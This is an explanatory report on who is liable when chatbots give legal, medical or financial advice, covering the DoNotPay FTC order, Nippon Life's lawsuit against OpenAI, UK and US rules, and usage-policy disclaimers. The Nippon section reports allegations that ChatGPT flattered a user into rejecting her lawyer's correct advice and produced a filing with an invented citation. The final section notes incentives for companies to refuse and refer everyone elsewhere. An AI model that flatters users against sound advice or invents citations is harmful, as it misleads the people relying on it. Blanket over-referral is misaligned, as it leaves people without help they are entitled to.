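The best-known US enforcement action over AI legal advice was about advertising. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and had hired no lawyers to check its legal features. In January 2025 the commissioners voted 5–0 to approve a final order. According to the FTC, DoNotPay must pay $193,000, notify people who subscribed between 2021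 and 2023, and stop claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. The ABA Journal reported that the company settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC would find it harder to bring this kind of case against a company that gave equally poor advice but made no such claim.

### Nippon Life against OpenAI

On 4 March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago, in one of the first cases to test whether a chatbot's maker can be liable for practising law. According to Kalish, Nippon alleges that Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with it in January 2024 and wanted to reopen the claim a year later. Her attorney told her that the release she had signed ruled this out. Nippon alleges that she then uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit", and that ChatGPT agreed she had.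 It alleges that she dismissed her attorneys and used ChatGPT to produce more than 60 filings in two lawsuits, and that the filings contained one invented citation.

If this account is right, Dela Torre already had a correct answer from an expert, and ChatGPT's sycophancy helped persuade her to reject it. But it is her opponent, Nippon, that is seeking compensation, after having to pay lawyers to respond. *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* reports that Nippon seeks $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. Nippon's complaint (2026) accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement contract and practising law without a licence.

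In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law (The Law Reporters, *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, 2026). OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT predicts words and cannot have the knowledge or intention needed to help someone abuse the courts. Nippon replies that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained ChatGPT and is responsible for it. The case was still pending on 9 October.

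OpenAI can consistently say that ChatGPT has no intentions and praise it for widening access to justice, although Kalish accuses the company of inconsistency. A book of legal forms also helps people without intending anything. The harder problem for OpenAI is that a company can be responsible for a product that has no intentions. But Nippon has made its own case harder by relying on the Illinois statute for unlicensed individuals instead of the 1917 ban on corporations, which Kalish considers the obvious fit. As a result, even a clear ruling might settle less than either side hopes.

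### Financial advice and the UK's new middle category

In Britain, a firm generally needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority to advise people on buying or selling particular investments. It would normally need this to recommend a named fund to a particular saver, but not to explain why shares tend to beat cash over 20 years. It is less clear how the rule applies to a technology company whose chatbot names a fund when a user asks.

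In April 2026 the FCA introduced targeted support, a category between guidance and full advice. It lets an authorised firm suggest a product or course of action designed for a group of customers in similar circumstances, without reviewing each person's finances in full. For example, a bank could suggest investing to customers who hold large sums in cash and appear to have no expensive debts. The FCA wants to reach the many people who never pay for advice. In its 2024 survey, only 9% of adults had received regulated advice in the previous year.

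A bank could deliver such support through a chatbot and would remain responsible for it. Someone who makes a bad investment on ChatGPT's advice generally cannot complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service or claim from the industry's compensation scheme, because both cover authorised firms.

US law makes a similar distinction. Anyone paid to advise on securities as a business usually has to register and must act in the client's interest. Publishers of impersonal investment newsletters are exempt, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1985. A portfolio based on a user's age, income and attitude to risk does not look impersonal, so chatbot makers may find this exemption hard to claim.

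### What the companies' terms do

Since October 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* have prohibited using its products to provide "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice", unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. ChatGPT continued to answer such questions, although some users thought it would stop. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* explains that the tools work as before and that the changes are essentially an attempt to limit the company's liability.

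The clause most clearly covers a business that uses OpenAI's models to advise its customers. It is a poor fit for a woman who asks ChatGPT about her own headache, because ChatGPT itself gives the advice. OpenAI's health features also draw on users' medical records, so the company clearly expects users to ask about their own cases.

Google and Anthropic also use their terms to shift liability to users, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*. Brenda Leong, a lawyer quoted in the article, thinks people bear some responsibility for understanding that the machine is "definitely not your lawyer, your doctor, or your financial adviser". That is reasonable, but earlier evidence suggests disclaimers do little to help people recognise a wrong answer.

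Terms also have legal limits. In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 prevents a business from excluding liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. A contract with the user also does not bind outsiders such as Nippon, which never agreed to it.

### State laws on AI that poses as a professional

Several US states have made it illegal for AI to pose as a licensed professional. A California law in force since January 2026 bans AI products from using titles or wording that imply the advice comes from a licensed health professional. The Nelson family's suit invokes a state provision of this kind. In the spring, New York legislators were advancing a bill that would also cover other professions and let affected users sue.

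In August 2025, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may still use it for administrative work. Nevada passed a similar law the same year.

Laws against impersonation protect people who believe a human expert is involved, but not those who know that ChatGPT is software and trust it anyway, as Winters apparently did. A chatbot that says it is not a doctor would comply with these laws even if it then told a patient with a blood clot to rest at home.

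### Would stricter rules protect people or leave them without help?

The case for stricter rules is that developers are better able than laypeople to prevent harm, because they can test a model on thousands of cases. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that healthcare providers made a similar argument to the FDA in October, when they asked it to hold developers responsible for generative AI devices. Liability would also give companies a financial reason to fix known faults before release.

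Opponents reply that some users cannot afford a professional or get an appointment, as KFF's poll found. Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) cites Doctronic, an AI service in Utah that renews prescriptions for $4. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could delay access to useful tools, though it accepts that rules can be too lax as well as too strict. Reason and the Chamber generally favor light regulation, but one can share their concern about access without sharing that preference. Lynn White, the Californian tenant who overturned her eviction with help from chatbots, might have lost her home under a strict ban.

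How far liability would reduce access depends on the rate of serious harm, which nobody knows. Suppose each serious injury costs a company $1 million. If one conversation in 100,000 causes one, liability adds $10 to the average cost of a conversation, and free advice would probably disappear. At one in 10 million, it adds 10 cents, which a large company could absorb or recover through subscriptions.

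If courts punish harmful answers but never harmful refusals, they will strengthen companies' existing incentive to refer everyone to a professional. A court could instead ask whether the company tested the product, made it ask users about known danger signs, and fixed faults it knew about. A company that had done this would not have to pay for every wrong answer, though some injured users would get no compensation.

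Regulators can also license AI services that accept a professional's responsibilities. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law, an English firm that uses AI to help people and small businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court. Named solicitors answer for its work, and it must carry the same insurance as any other law firm. Clients therefore get low-cost help and have someone to sue. But this arrangement is much easier to make for a service that handles one type of claim than for a chatbot that answers any question, and Garfield.Law cannot help, for example, a tenant facing eviction.
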